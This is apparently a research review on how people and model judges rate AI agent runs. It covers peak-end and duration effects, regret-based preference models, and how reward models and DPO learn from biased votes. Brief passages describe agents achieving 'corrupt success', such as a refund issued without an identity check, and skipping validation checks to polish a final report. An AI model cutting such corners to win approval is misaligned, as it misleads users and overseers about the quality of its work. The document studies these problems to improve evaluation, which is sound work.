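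The number of steps in a run and the time it takes often diverge. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on tasks written by experts, Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 160 steps and 80 minutes. GPT-6 Astra scored almost as well with 33 steps in 36 minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash took the most steps, 166, but needed only 40 minutes.

The number of steps is also an unreliable sign of quality. Within each model in that test, it was almost unrelated to the score (correlations between −0.15 and 0.17). *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that all 19 coding agents it examined took more steps when they failed than when they succeeded. But on tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful agents took about 10 percent more steps. The first pattern arises because hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. The second may arise because capable agents keep working where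 others stop. So a judge who always rewarded or always punished extra steps would often be wrong.

### Longer runs won on DSArena

Sun and colleagues collected their 2,038 votes from 779 users over four months. Each user picked one model, and the site paired it with a second. The site showed the two finished analyses in random order and hid the models' names until the user voted. It also recorded nine measurements of each run.

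The table shows how each measurement related to winning. The first column of figures gives the share of comparisons won by the run with the larger value. The second adjusts for which models were competing, since a strong model might run longer but win for other reasons. The third also adjusts for the other eight measurements.

| Measurement | Larger value won | Odds ratio, adjusted for models | Odds ratio, adjusted for everything (95% interval) |
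|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 69.3% | 1.83 | 1.59 (1.29–1.99) |
| Model turns | 62.4% | 1.51 | 0.99 (0.67–1.48) |
| Tool calls | 64.1% | 1.48 | 1.08 (0.74–1.55) |
| Tokens | 49.7% | 1.56 | 0.94 (0.66–1.32) |
| Files created | 67.2% | 1.48 | 1.24 (1.01–1.57) |
| Pages | 50.4% | 1.31 | 0.73 (0.45–1.14) |
| Words | 68.3% | 1.28 | 0.81 (0.52–1.26) |
| Figures | 57.2% | 1.51 | 1.68 (1.36–2.14) |
| Tables | 68.7% | 1.68 | 1.58 (1.34–1.91) |

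An odds ratio of 1 means no association. A ratio of 1.59 for running time means that if two runs would otherwise win equally often, the one that is longer by one standard deviation wins 61 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues compare running times as ratios, so 20 minutes against 10 counts about the same as 40 against 20.

Runs with more steps and more words won more often, but this association disappeared after the full adjustment. Such runs also tend to last longer and contain more figures and tables, and those features account for their advantage. Steps could still have an effect. Model turns and tool calls measure nearly the same thing, so the analysis can't separate them well, and the interval for turns runs from a one-third cut in the odds of winning to an increase of almost half.

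Adjusting for model strength changes the result for tokens. The run that used more tokens won only half the time, but the odds ratio rises to 1.56 after the adjustment. Weaker models probably used more tokens overall, which hid the advantage that runs with more tokens had when the models were equally strong. In *3D GameDev Arena*, extra tokens went with more votes only when agents used them to test the running game. The two agent set-ups that players liked best also wrote the least code. Players could see neither the tokens nor the code, so they were presumably responding to a game that worked better. Votes also don't reflect what the tokens cost, which is one argument for scoring efficiency separately.

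### Charts, correctness and model judges

Figures and tables had about as strong an independent association with winning as running time did. They may reflect a better analysis or just make a report look better. Sun and colleagues searched the 500 pairs they had given to model judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro) for conflicts between appearance and accuracy. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct.

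Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these 37 cases (40.5 percent), while the model judges chose it in 68 to 78 percent. In one case about how long patients survived, the user preferred the report with stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other. Two of them explained that the report they chose dealt properly with patients whose outcome was still unknown and did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

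The comparison favours the model judges, because the report counted as more correct was the one they agreed was more correct, and no independent expert checked. With only 37 cases, the users' true rate could be anywhere between about 26 and 57 percent, so they may have had no overall preference for either charts or correctness. Even so, the result gives no sign that users reliably notice better statistics when the other report looks better.

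The wider comparison on the 500 pairs shows what else the two groups favoured.

| Share of pairs in which the evaluator chose the run with | Users | Average of three model judges |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| More files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| Longer running time | 62.6% | 68.9% |

Users leaned more towards visual reports than model judges did. The judges leaned more towards signs of work, and their written explanations often mentioned validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. These differences also changed the leaderboard, as rankings based on each judge's votes correlated with the users' ranking at only 0.46 to 0.64.

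The 500 pairs may not represent the whole dataset. Users chose the report with more pages in 69 percent of those pairs but in only 50 percent of all comparisons, a larger gap than random sampling would plausibly produce.

### Why might longer runs win?

The simplest explanation is that longer runs contain better work. In one comparison about health spending, the winning agent fitted a separate model for each country instead of a single one for all of them. In another, about house prices, the winner tested its predictions on data it had held back. None of the nine measurements directly measures this kind of work, so running time may be a proxy for it. Model judges don't have to wait for a run, yet they chose the longer one more often than users did, which fits this explanation. But they may also favor work that only looks thorough.

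People might instead take time as a sign of effort, and effort as a sign of quality. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that began to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 (6.11). Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31 percent took it to mean the AI was thinking. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), many users of chatbots that display their reasoning also described thinking time as effort by the chatbot.

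*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides the best evidence on real votes. It uses data from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a visitor typed a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site randomly either requested a new answer or reused a stored one. New answers appeared as the model wrote them, over a median of 4.3 seconds, while stored answers appeared almost at once.

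The instant answers lost heavily. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes both when they appeared gradually and when they arrived at once. The same text won 57 percent of its decisive votes when visitors watched it appear and 29 percent when it arrived at once. Visitors also called the instant version less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect, although the words were identical. The way an answer is delivered can therefore change how people judge its content, and they may not realise it.

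However, extra time brought no clear benefit when an answer appeared gradually. Chen and colleagues used days when busy servers slowed a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the question. Doubling the time changed an answer's chance of winning by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. An answer with about 2.7 times as much text won 13.9 percentage points more often. If agent runs work the same way, users reward the extra output rather than the extra time. That is an extrapolation, because the typical chatbot answer in this part of the study took 20 seconds, while an average DSArena run took 12 minutes.

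Some users may barely notice how long a run takes. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Eleven switched to other work while an agent ran. Ten said they often watched it, though most found its log hard to follow. Someone who is answering email loses little if the agent takes another five minutes, and a paid annotator who receives two finished runs doesn't wait at all.

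Long waits discourage users, but votes may not show it. On compar:IA, doubling the wait for the first answers lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23 percent, and most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. A delay that affects both answers cannot show up in a vote between them. On DSArena, users sometimes stopped an unfinished run after its rival had finished, and 81 percent of these stops came within ten minutes. Votes come only from pairs in which both agents finished, so the results leave out the runs that users found too slow to wait for and make users look more patient than they are.

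The recency effect could also favor longer runs. The slower agent's report arrives last, so a user who starts reading as soon as the first report is ready will read the slower agent's report second, shortly before voting. The user may then give that report more weight because they read it last, even if they never think about how long the run took.

We can't tell from Sun and colleagues' data which explanation is right, because running times weren't randomly assigned and longer runs would win under either explanation. An experiment could deliver the same pair of finished reports with different delays, and tell only some users how long each run supposedly took. If only thoroughness matters, neither the delay nor the stated time should affect the vote. If users take time as a sign of effort, a report should win more often when they believe it took longer. The experimenters would also need to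 vary the order in which the reports arrive separately from the delay.

### How long a fault lasted

Fredrickson and Kahneman's films and the cold-water trials tested how people respond when something bad lasts longer. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a fault that continues over many steps. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) provides the best evidence about an AI system, from three experiments with 33 people each.

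Participants saw sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks, with red highlights on the people an AI system had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the highlights by hand. Some sequences had no errors, and others had errors in 2 to 10 images. Participants rated the system's performance on each image from 0 to 100, watched the sequence again, and then rated the whole sequence. In the first experiment, the errors were people the system had missed. The other two experiments also included objects it had mistaken for people.

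| Images with an error | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.9 | 76.7 | 74.2 |
| 3 | 55.5 | 70.9 | 66.9 |
| 4 to 9 | 56.1 | 70.7 | 68.4 |
| 10 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 62.8 |

Ratings fell when an error lasted longer than two images, so participants did not ignore its duration completely. But in all three experiments, the differences between three and ten affected images could easily be due to chance. A judge who averaged the images would keep lowering the rating as more images were affected. If an image without an error is worth 95 and one with an error is worth 55, the average is 87 with two affected images, 83 with three and 55 with ten. In the first experiment, participants' ratings had already dropped to about 56 at three images and stayed there.

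Participants also rated whole sequences lower than the average of their own ratings for the images. When the system missed people who were easy to see, participants rated the sequence 54 and its images 69 on average. A few bad images seem to have lowered the rating of the whole sequence, as the peak–end rule predicts for the worst moment. Ratings depended far more on how serious the error was than on how long it lasted. When the system missed people who were hard to see, ratings averaged 36 if the people were on the tracks close to the train and 82 if they were far away and off the tracks. Participants judged the system by the danger even though they knew it could not assess danger.

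The sequences with brief and lasting errors showed different scenes, so the scenes may explain part of the pattern. Still, studies of video quality found something similar. *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) found that the length of a picture fault had little effect on ratings of a 30-second clip, while the fault's worst intensity predicted them best. In streaming studies, viewers gave lower ratings when the video froze for longer, but the effect began to level off at about 2 seconds in *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming* (2020) and seemed to weaken after about 4 seconds in *Towards Perceptually Optimized End-to-end Adaptive Video Streaming* (2018).

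If the same holds for agent runs, judges will mark an agent down less for using the wrong column for one step and then correcting it than for using it for ten steps. They may mark it down hardly more for 50 steps than for ten, unless the extra steps make the result visibly worse.

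## When is it a mistake to give the end or the worst step more weight?

Giving the end or the worst step more weight is a mistake when it makes a judge prefer the run that serves the user less well. Whether it does depends on what the user wants, which may be a good result, sound decisions by the agent or a low cost. Each of these standards can justify counting some steps more than others.

For many tasks, the final state is most of what matters. Suppose one agent breaks a program at step 10 and repairs it at step 15, while another breaks it at step 40 and never repairs it. A judge who looks only at the end will prefer the first agent, and so will a user who needs a working program.

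One irreversible action can also rightly outweigh fifty good ones. If fifty useful steps are worth 0.1 each and deleting the only copy of a contract is worth −20, the run's total is −15. A judge can reach this total by adding up the values, without counting the deletion for more than the harm it did.

Judging a run by its worst step is a mistake when the other steps together matter more. Suppose one run has a single error that takes the user five hours to fix, and another has four errors that take three hours each. A judge who compares only the worst errors will choose the run with four, and the user will spend 12 hours fixing errors instead of five.

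The length of a run matters only because of its bad effects, such as fees, a missed deadline or a longer outage of the user's website.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) argues that tests of agents miss "corrupt success" when they check only the outcome. For example, an agent might issue the correct refund without confirming the customer's identity. The paper therefore also scores what the run cost, how well the agent informed and served the user, and whether it followed the rules and based its statements on what it had found. By that standard, a judge who forgives the missing identity check because the refund was correct gives the ending too much weight.

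### How far a run fell short of the best available

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two accounts of how people choose between short stretches of behaviour. One is the standard account, in which people go by partial return, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. The other is that they go by regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best the agent could have done. When actions have predictable results, the formula for regret is:

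Regret = V(start) − [r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V(end)]

V, the value of a state, is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would still earn from there. Perfect behaviour has a regret of 0. Knox and colleagues use negative regret as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, so lower regret makes a choice more likely.

Suppose two agents are repairing a program, each step carries a penalty of 1, and the best possible agent would need five more steps. The judge sees two steps from each agent. Agent A finds the fault, which leaves three steps to go. Agent B edits the wrong file and will have to undo its changes, which leaves seven.

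| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the starting state | −5 | −5 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the final state | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the standard model predicts that judges will split evenly. The regret model predicts that 98 percent will choose A. The predictions differ only because the two agents ended up in different places, and few people would call it a bias to take that into account.

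The starting state matters too. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit to one that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened to it yet. The regret model ranks the second higher because it began in danger and ended in safety.

To see which account fits real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants first learned a game in which a van crosses a grid of streets. Reaching the destination added 50 to the score, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and each move subtracted a small amount. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short van journeys. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

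The values of the start and end states influenced these choices beyond the sum of rewards. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the journey that improved the van's position more (rank correlations of at least 0.3). The regret model also predicted choices better. It typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for partial return and 50 percent for guessing (average penalties of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69, where lower is better). The improvement is modest, and the regret model still left much of what people chose unexplained.

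These participants could see the whole map and had learned what everything was worth, but someone judging an agent often has to guess how much work remains. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model is less suited to judges who cannot recognise good behaviour.

The finding also concerns fragments, but most trajectory-level preferences concern complete runs. If two runs start from the same state, have predictable steps and end with nothing left to gain or lose, both final states have a value of 0 and the two models make identical predictions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the models also agree on complete runs that begin and end in the same state. So the van experiment doesn't by itself justify giving extra weight to the last steps of a finished run. But an agent's task often has consequences after the agent stops, because the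 user is left with the program or data it produced.

When luck affects the result, regret can separate a good decision from a good result. Suppose an agent can do nothing, for a reward of 0, or take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 10. The gamble's average reward is −0.5, so taking it has a regret of 0.5 whether the agent wins or loses. By partial return, a winning gamble looks far better than doing nothing. A judge who rewards the win is right that this user got a good result, but shows the outcome bias described earlier by treating the gamble as a good decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either regret or partial return, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

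Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, extend the idea to written reasoning. They argue that people who read an unfinished solution imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. A training method built on this assumption improved results on mathematics problems and on human preference data. That is only indirect evidence about how people judge, since a method can train a model well even if its assumption about people is inaccurate.

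### The judge's forecast of what comes next

The regret model assumes that judges know the true value of each state. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop this assumption. They propose that people choose by the bootstrapped return, which adds the judge's own forecast to the rewards so far:

Bootstrapped return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V(end)

Here V is what the judge expects to follow from the final state, and this expectation can be wrong. In the paper's example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly. A short path takes it to the left edge of a grid, and a longer one takes it towards the treasure. Two judges who share this goal can prefer different paths because they disagree about how the grid works. One who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers the longer path, while one who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right prefers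 the shorter one.

Judges of finished agent runs can disagree in the same way. Suppose two agents each write a script. The first agent's steps are worth 3 in total and the second's are worth 2, but the first script is harder to change. A judge who expects the user to run the script only once forecasts a later value of 0 for both, and chooses the first with a probability of 73 percent. A judge who expects the first script's untidy code to cause the user trouble later might forecast −3 for it and 0 for the second. The scores are then 0 and 2, and this judge chooses the second with a probability of 88 percent. If the forecast is right, this judge has a good reason to give the final state a lot of weight.

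If both runs start from the same state, actions have predictable results, and the judge's forecast is correct, bootstrapped return and regret predict the same choice. Their predictions can differ when the forecast is wrong. A judge who remembers the run perfectly may then still overvalue its ending because of a false belief about the task.

Marklund and Van Roy tested whether a learner could recover the shared goal despite such false beliefs. They simulated two judges who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believed the robot could pass through walls. A learner that estimated rewards and forecasts separately found nearly the same reward from either judge's choices, though it needed about 15,000 comparisons to do so with reasonable accuracy. It learned faster when both paths in each comparison ended in the same place, because the forecasts then cancelled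 out. The simulation shows what a learner could do if judges followed the formula, but it didn't test whether people do.

A learner that assumes people judge by partial return doesn't separate their forecast of what comes next from the reward. It can therefore mistake a useful step toward a goal for something the judge wants in itself, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows.

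### What the judge thinks the agent can do

A forecast also depends on how capable the agent seems. A shortcut along a cliff edge is a good route for an excellent driver but a dangerous one for a careless driver. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) used videos of a simulated self-driving car to test whether beliefs about an agent's capability change people's preferences.

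One group first watched the car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally. In one clip of each pair, the car drove faster and left less room for error, and in the other it drove more cautiously. Participants were told that their answers would help improve the car.

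People who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the safe-video group about two times in three. Neither group differed reliably from the control group. The analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence, so the size of the effect among ordinary annotators is uncertain.

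Everyone saw the same clips, so beliefs from outside a run can change how people judge it. Suppose an agent ends a run by updating a live database without testing the change, and the update works. A judge who trusts the agent may see time saved, while one who has watched it fail may worry about what will happen the next time it skips the test. Both have a reason for their view if the vote is meant to shape the agent's future behaviour, but the worry is irrelevant if the question is only which run went better.

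Dandekar and colleagues also used simulated judges to examine how a judge's wrong beliefs about an agent affect training. Their agent crossed a grid with cliffs, and the judges assumed that some share of its moves would be random. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 on average when the judge assumed no random moves, but 3.47 when the judge assumed that half were random. Accurate beliefs usually, but not always, gave the best results. An agent with 10 percent random moves earned more when the judge assumed it made none (3.11) than when the judge assumed the correct 10 percent (1.47).

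A late error might show that an agent is less capable than it seemed, but an early error usually shows this just as well. A judge who penalizes a late error more therefore needs another reason, such as signs that the agent was getting worse as the run went on.

### A preference for early progress, stated openly

Some evaluators weight timing on purpose. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) ranks runs by when they make progress, so if two agents make the same progress, the one that makes it sooner ranks higher. The method uses logs of progress and needs no human votes. Suppose two agents clean a data set (40 percent of the task), fit a model (30 percent) and write a report (30 percent).

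| Progress completed | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (clean data) | Step 5 | Step 12 |
| 70% (model fitted) | Step 15 | Step 18 |
| 100% (report written) | Step 30 | Step 25 |

Diaz proposes three rules, which don't all favour the same run in this pair. Lexicographic return takes the highest level of progress that the runs reached at different times and favours the run that reached it first. B finished first, so B wins. Return-paired preference compares which run reached each level first and weights the result by the size of the stage. A was first for 70 percent of the task and B for 30 percent, so A wins by 0.4. Interval-paired preference compares how long each stage took. A was faster at cleaning the data, but B was faster at the other two stages, so B wins by 0.2.

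Across five groups of benchmarks, comparing only success and failure produced a tie 75 percent of the time, while Diaz's rules produced one about 35 percent of the time. The rules also correctly found no significant difference between two sets of runs by the same model. Diaz then used simple simulated worlds in which the true ranking of the agents was known because each had a different amount of random error. The rules recovered at least 94 percent of that ranking, compared with 13 percent for success alone. However, this test suits rules about timing, because random errors tend to make an agent slower.

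*World Potential Model* (2026) builds a similar preference for early progress into a training objective, with a setting ρ that controls its strength. In its example, when ρ is 0.9, a run with progress of 1, 1, 1 over three steps scores 1, and a run with 0, 0, 1 scores 0.81. When ρ is 1, the two runs score the same.

Stating a timing preference openly lets users decide whether they share it. Early progress is valuable if someone may stop the run or can use partial results. It is worth little to a user who sees only the final report, if that report would arrive at the same time either way. Diaz accepts that some users may not want a timing preference. The rules also assume that progress never falls, so a judge can't use them to decide how much to deduct when an agent ruins finished work near the end.

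### Tests for justified end weight

A researcher can separate good reasons from bias by changing one feature of a run and keeping fixed whatever could justify a different verdict.

| What changes | What stays the same | Result that would suggest a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the closing message | Every step, the files and all facts in the message | The warmer message wins more votes |
| Position of a repaired error | The steps, the final state and the total time | The run wins less often when the error comes late |
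| Whether a backup exists | The deletion and its position | Judges who know about the backup mark the deletion down just as much |
| One large error or several small ones | The total cost to the user | The run with one large error loses more votes |

Both versions of the closing message must contain the same information. If only one version includes the fact that two districts had missing data, judges have good reason to prefer it, because the user will act on what the message says. The researcher should change only features such as warmth or confidence in tone, and check that readers of both versions draw the same conclusions about the result.

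The experiment proposed earlier, in which an agent analyses five districts and the position of one repaired error varies between versions, would test the effect of the order of steps. Partial return, regret and bootstrapped return all predict equal win rates if the versions start and end in the same state and contain steps of the same value. Judges should also see the same record of the agent's past work, so that they begin with similar beliefs about its ability.

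A preference for early progress would not explain a penalty for late errors in this test. Suppose each district takes four steps and the error adds four more. If the error comes first, the agent finishes the districts at steps 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. If it comes last, the agent finishes them at steps 4, 8, 12, 16 and 24. The run with the late error is better under two of Diaz's rules, and the runs tie under interval-paired preference. People who prefer the run with the early error are not following any of these rules.

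Experiments that hold the final state constant cannot show how much weight a bad final state deserves. To find out, a researcher could leave an error unrepaired and have judges choose between the faulty run and a flawless one that takes longer. The researcher would vary the extra time until judges are evenly split. Suppose the error takes the user ten minutes to fix, wherever in the run it occurred. If judges would accept 15 extra minutes to avoid an early error but 40 to avoid a late one, they are giving the late error more weight than its effect on the user justifies.

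## What reward does a learner infer from judgments weighted this way?

If judges give extra weight to a run's best moment and its ending, a reward model fitted to their votes will tend to overvalue both and give ordinary steps in the middle almost no reward. A model that scores each step separately can only approximate their judgments, while one that takes the whole run as input can match them exactly. Most of these conclusions come from calculation. Researchers have tested reward models that take a run's history into account, but not on votes with a known peak–end bias.

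### Two runs and three judges

Suppose two agents analyse the same sales data in five steps. Each of the steady agent's steps is worth 3 to the user. The showy agent starts slowly, draws a brilliant chart, makes a small mistake and finishes with a polished report, and its steps are worth 1, 0, 6, −1 and 4. Assume that the user's benefit is the sum of these values, so the steady run is better.

| How the judge scores a run | Steady run | Showy run | Chance of choosing the showy run |
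|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all steps | 15 | 10 | 0.7% |
| Average of all steps | 3 | 2 | 27% |
| Mean of peak and end | 3 | 5 | 88% |

The last column comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. A judge who sums the steps almost never chooses the showy run, and one who averages them also tends to choose the steady run. A judge who follows the peak–end rule usually chooses the showy run.

### What an additive reward model learns

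The results in this part are derived rather than measured. Suppose a learner assigns a reward to each kind of step, adds up the rewards in each run, and fits them to votes from peak–end judges. To predict that 88 percent choose the showy run, its total must exceed the steady run's by 2. Many sets of rewards would produce this difference. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that comparisons of clips constrain only their order and do not identify a unique reward for each step.

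If every reward starts at zero and the learner has no information about how the steps resemble each other, ordinary gradient training gives each showy step a reward of 0.07 and the steady step a reward of −0.33. Each vote for the showy run raises the rewards of its five steps equally, so the showy agent's mistake gets the same reward as its brilliant chart. The vote lowers the steady step's reward by five times as much, because that step occurs five times.

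With more pairs, the learner can find out which steps tend to appear in winning runs, and can then easily pick up the judges' extra weight on the ending. Suppose a judge counts the last step twice, so a five-step run scores r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + 2r₅. An additive model can reproduce this score exactly by doubling the reward for the last step, if it can tell which step is last. This is easy in an agent run, because a final report looks nothing like a tool call. Any other reliable marker of the end, such as a closing summary, would also work.

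A model that cannot recognise the ending has to give every step the same weight. If the steps vary in quality independently and by the same amount, the best single weight is about 1.2, the average of the judge's five weights. The rest of the judge's preference for good endings then looks like noise.

The peak is harder to copy because the highest value in a run is not a sum over its steps, but a reward that rises steeply with quality can approximate it. To show this, we can add 1 to every score in the example so that none is negative, which leaves the gap between the two sums unchanged. We can then raise each score to a power p and add the results.

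| Power p | Steady run | Showy run | Share of the showy total from its best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 47% |
| 2 | 80 | 79 | 62% |
| 3 | 320 | 477 | 72% |
| 5 | 5,120 | 19,965 | 84% |

As p grows, ranking runs by this total approaches ranking them by their best step. Suppose the best step scores M in one run and a lower value, m, in another run with n steps. The first run's total is at least Mᵖ, and the second's is at most nmᵖ. The first run therefore ranks higher whenever (M/m)ᵖ exceeds n. In the example, M is 7, m is 4 and n is 5, so any power above about 2.9 is enough.

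Longer runs need a much steeper reward. If two runs have 28 steps each and one run's best step is 10 percent better than the other's, p must reach about 35 to guarantee that the runs are ranked by their best steps. A fitted model would probably have a much lower p and only approximate this ranking, by giving excellent steps more reward than they deserve and modest ones less.

A steep penalty for errors has a similar effect. In the earlier pair of runs, one had a single five-hour error and the other had four three-hour errors. If the model cubes the number of hours for each error, the penalties are 125 and 108, so it ranks the run with four errors higher.

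Because of duration neglect, the learner infers no penalty for filler, meaning steps that add nothing useful. A filler step that is neither the peak nor the end leaves a peak–end judge's score unchanged. If two runs differ only in such a step, the votes split evenly, and an additive model has to give the step a reward of zero. Suppose each filler step lowers the run's value to the user by 0.1 because of the time and fees it takes. Thirty of them lower the value by 3, enough for a judge who sums the steps to choose the shorter run 95 percent of the time, but the reward learned from peak–end judges omits this loss. Useful but unremarkable steps, such as checking a total, also get a reward close to zero.

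Filler could even receive a positive reward if longer runs win for other reasons. On DSArena, runs with more tool calls won more often, but other features, such as running time and the number of charts, accounted for their advantage. A reward model without access to those features might reward the tool calls themselves.

*SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate a computer, averages its step scores instead of summing them so that extra steps don't automatically raise the reward. But averaging can penalise useful work. Adding a step worth 1 to the steady run raises its sum from 15 to 16 but lowers its average from 3 to 2.67.

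### A simulated judge who favours recent steps

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested how well learners cope with imperfect judges. They used simulated judges, because the true reward is then known and the researchers can measure how well the trained agent does. One of the judges is short-sighted and scores a clip of H steps as follows:

Score = γᴴ⁻¹r₁ + γᴴ⁻²r₂ + … + γr_H₋₁ + r_H

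When γ is 0.9, each step counts 90 percent as much as the one after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65 percent of the total weight, and the first step counts less than 1 percent as much as the last.

This judge has a recency bias but does not follow the peak–end rule. It would score the steady run at 12.3 and the showy run at 8.6, so it would still choose the steady run, which is the better one. It would prefer the showy run only if γ were below about 0.29, when the last step counts for almost everything.

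The experiments used simulated robots that walked, pressed a button or swept an object into place. Lee and colleagues report that the learners often did poorly when judges gave random or mistaken answers. The experiments never compared clips of different lengths, so they could not show the effects of duration neglect.

Short clips may also hide the effects of end weight. The same movement in a long walk can come first in one clip and last in another, so a learner that ignores position will give it roughly its average weight. A final report, in contrast, comes last in every complete run. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that complete runs also make it harder to work out which steps deserve credit.

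Simulated judges can also be a poor guide to real ones. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained simulated walkers either on votes from people, with fifty voting on each pair of clips, or on labels from a simulated judge that summed the true rewards. The table shows the agents' performance relative to an agent trained on the true reward, which would score 1.

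| Task | Human votes, up to the last round of feedback | Simulated labels, same period | Human votes, after the last round | Simulated labels, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The two kinds of label worked about equally well at first, but the agents trained on human votes later fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. The study does not show whether peaks or endings contributed to the gap.

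### How direct preference optimisation spreads a label over a run

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model, so these distortions directly change the probabilities of actions. For each pair, training raises the log-probability of every action in the preferred run by an amount proportional to β × (1 − P), where P is the probability that the policy currently gives to the judge's choice. It lowers the log-probability of every action in the rejected run by the same amount.

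At the start of training, the policy matches its frozen copy, so P is 0.5. With β at 0.1, the push is 0.05 per action. If a judge prefers the showy run, the mistake worth −1 gets a push of +0.05, the same as the chart worth 6, and each of the steady agent's good steps gets −0.05. Averaged over many votes, the push on the mistake is about +0.04 with peak–end judges and would be about −0.05 with summing judges.

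Equal reinforcement raises the probability of some actions more than others. An action the policy already takes 90 percent of the time can become only slightly more likely, while one it takes 20 percent of the time can become much more likely. An unusual mistake in a winning run can therefore gain more probability than the routine good steps around it.

If a mistake appears as often in losing runs as in winning ones, DPO's pushes to raise and lower its probability roughly cancel over many pairs. A peak–end judge does not react to a small mistake in the middle of a run. If the mistake is also unrelated to the peak and the ending, DPO on average neither encourages nor discourages it, so the policy keeps making it.

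A good ending reinforces poor steps in the middle of a run more systematically when the two are connected. For example, an agent that skips a check may have more budget left to polish its report. If the polished report wins votes, DPO also makes skipping the check more likely. When there are few votes and many steps, DPO can also reinforce poor steps that happen to occur in runs with good endings. *InT* (2026), which studies a related problem in training on final answers, warns that in runs of hundreds of steps, the noise from rewarding or punishing every step equally can overwhelm the useful signal.

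Some theory is more favourable to DPO. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that a DPO-trained policy contains an implicit reward for each token, and that DPO can represent any set of token rewards in text generation. A label on a whole answer can therefore still teach the policy something about the answer's parts, if the data contain enough varied comparisons.

But even unlimited comparisons of complete runs cannot determine exactly how the reward is divided among a run's steps. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by moving reward between steps, without changing the total for any run from the same starting point. The steady run's rewards could be 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3, or 0, 0, 0, 0 and 15. Both total 15 and predict the same votes.

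*ForkGRPO* (2026) measured how often a single signal for a whole run gives steps the wrong credit, using language models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. By its estimates, about 8 to 38 percent of segments in failed answers had raised the expected final reward, and about 1 to 5 percent of segments in successful answers had lowered it. These errors arose even though the signal reflected the actual outcome, so biased votes would probably add more errors.

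Comparing single steps avoids much of the problem. *TGPO* (2025), a training method for web agents, arranges attempts in a tree and compares different actions taken from the same state. It gives more weight to pairs in which the choice made a larger difference to the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training, reports that pairing whole runs instead lowers the success rate by about 6.5 percent, and attributes that figure to the TGPO work. Khorasani and colleagues also let judges compare two actions in one state, and the label then affects only those two actions.

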